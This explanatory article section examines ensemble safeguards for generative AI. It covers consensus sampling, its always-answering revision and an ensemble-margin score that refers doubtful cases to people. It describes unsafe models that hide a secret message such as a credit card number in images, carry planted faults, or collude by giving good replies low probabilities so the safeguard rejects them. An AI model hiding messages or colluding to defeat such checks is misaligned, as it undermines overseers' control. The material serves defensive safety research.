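The mode prediction can be wrong. If most training runs mistake a dog for a fox, a larger ensemble will return "fox" more reliably. Black and colleagues say that some training recipes usually produce a wrong answer. Their method was meant to make predictions consistent, and it does.

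### Consensus sampling

Counting votes doesn't work for long replies, because two language models almost never write the same one. In November 2025, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir proposed in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* to compare the probabilities that models assign to the same reply instead. They were especially concerned with harms nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

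The developer has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. She also chooses a maximum number of rounds, $R$. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the models at random and sample a reply $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models would give to $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these values divided by the average of all $k$.
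4. If the reply is not accepted, start again. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and two are safe. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.012, 0.010 and 0.008 to a reply, the two smallest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the algorithm accepts the reply 90% of the time. If an unsafe model assigns a probability of 0.3 to its own reply and the other two assign it 0.0001, the algorithm accepts it only 0.1% of the time.

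The probability of returning an unsafe reply is at most $R$ times the average probability of an unsafe reply among the $s$ safest models. The probability that a given round returns $y$ is the average of all $k$ models' probabilities of $y$ multiplied by the acceptance probability, which equals the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. This can't be more than the average probability of $y$ among the $s$ safest models. Adding up over all unsafe replies and $R$ rounds gives the bound on unsafe replies.

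If the two safe models each produce something unsafe once in a million replies and $R$ is 10, the algorithm does so at most ten times in a million, whatever the third model does. The developer doesn't have to define "unsafe", because the proof holds for any set of replies. But if the safest models fail 5% of the time on some jailbreak, the limit with ten rounds is 50%, which is useless. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to help more against a hidden fault planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

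The algorithm sometimes has to abstain to keep this guarantee. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all possible replies, of the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities the models assign to each reply. Each round succeeds with probability $Z$, so the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability $(1-Z)^R$. To limit this probability, more than half of the models must be safe and the safe models' probabilities must overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all replies, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, then $Z$ is at least 0.1. The algorithm then abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds. Lowering that maximum below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

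The outputs of ordinary language models may overlap very little, because small differences in wording add up over a long reply. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and note that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The method is more practical for short answers. For a yes-or-no decision, overlap just means that the models agree.

Their main demonstration avoided the problem. For each of 30 prompts, they used two ordinary image sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would reveal the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with the number, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and none with four. But both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The third source was also easy to reject because it gave its own picture a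 probability of 1. Even in this ideal case $Z$ is only about one half, so the expected abstention rates under the formula are 50% with one round and 6% with four. The observed rates were lower, but with only 30 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. It also points out that unsafe models can collude by giving very low probabilities to good replies, which makes the algorithm reject those replies. The limit on risk holds whatever the unsafe models do, but collusion can leave users with hardly any answers.

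The revised algorithm keeps a record of rejected replies. If all $R$ rounds fail, it makes a shortlist of the replies that had the highest acceptance probabilities, with at most $s$ on the list. For each one it adds up the largest $k-s$ of the models' probabilities, then returns the reply with the highest total. It therefore never abstains. The limit on its risk is

$$R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\rho(U),$$

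where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the risk when the algorithm has to use the shortlist.

The paper treats the second term as negligible, but it is negligible only if the models overlap enough. If $Z$ is 0.001 and $R$ is 20, the algorithm uses the shortlist 98% of the time, in cases where the original algorithm would have abstained. The formula then allows almost any level of risk. The final choice can even favour an unsafe reply. In the earlier three-model example, if the shortlist contained only the two replies described there, the algorithm would compare 0.012 with 0.3 and return the unsafe one.

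In the paper's experiments, the revised algorithm returned a reply from a safe model about six times as often as the original algorithm did, averaged over three conditions. This measure counts every abstention as a failure. The table separates abstentions from replies written by unsafe models. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of real models.

| Condition | Algorithm | Reply from a safe model | Reply from an unsafe model | No reply |
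|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Revised | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Revised | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The revision gives users far more usable replies, but it also returns about twice as many replies from unsafe models. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unsafe reply would be. For hidden messages or planted security flaws, where nobody can spot the harm afterwards, the original seems the better choice because it more often returns no reply.

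### Sending doubtful cases to a person

When a system abstains, somebody usually has to decide instead. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that companies selling high-risk systems in the European Union supply a tool that computes the conflict ratio for each person, so that users can refer high-conflict cases to a human. They consider this one way to meet the AI Act's requirement for information about accuracy for specific persons, though the Act doesn't prescribe such a tool.

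In September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, proposed a score for choosing which cases to refer. It applies to yes-or-no decisions and combines two signs of trouble. One is an average prediction close to 50%. The other is a prediction that changes when the input changes slightly. With $M$ models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and $S$ slightly altered copies $v_j$ of the input $x$, the score is

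$$\left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|,$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the models' average probability for "yes". The system refers the case to a person if the score is below a threshold. (One passage in the paper reverses this rule, but its algorithm and results follow the version given here.)

Suppose three models give probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%, and small alterations change them by 5 points on average. The score is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. If the models instead give 90%, 80% and 40%, and alterations change them by 10 points, the score is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. With a threshold of 0.25, a person would review only the second case.

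For language models, the researchers alter the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so the tester needs access to the model's internals.

Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, then measured what share of the system's wrong answers escaped review. About 40% escaped with one model, 25% with three, and 15% with all 100. Adding models beyond about ten made little difference. So a tester with only one checkpoint can also use the score, but would miss many more errors.

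Reviewers could have to check nearly a third of the sentence pairs. The ensemble of 100 was wrong on about 17% of the pairs, and the researchers allowed the system to refer up to 15 percentage points more than that. The test set had only 408 pairs, so 15% of the errors is about 11 answers. All 100 models also started from the same pretrained network. If they inherited a mistake from it and are confident about it, the score will be high and the case will not go to a reviewer.
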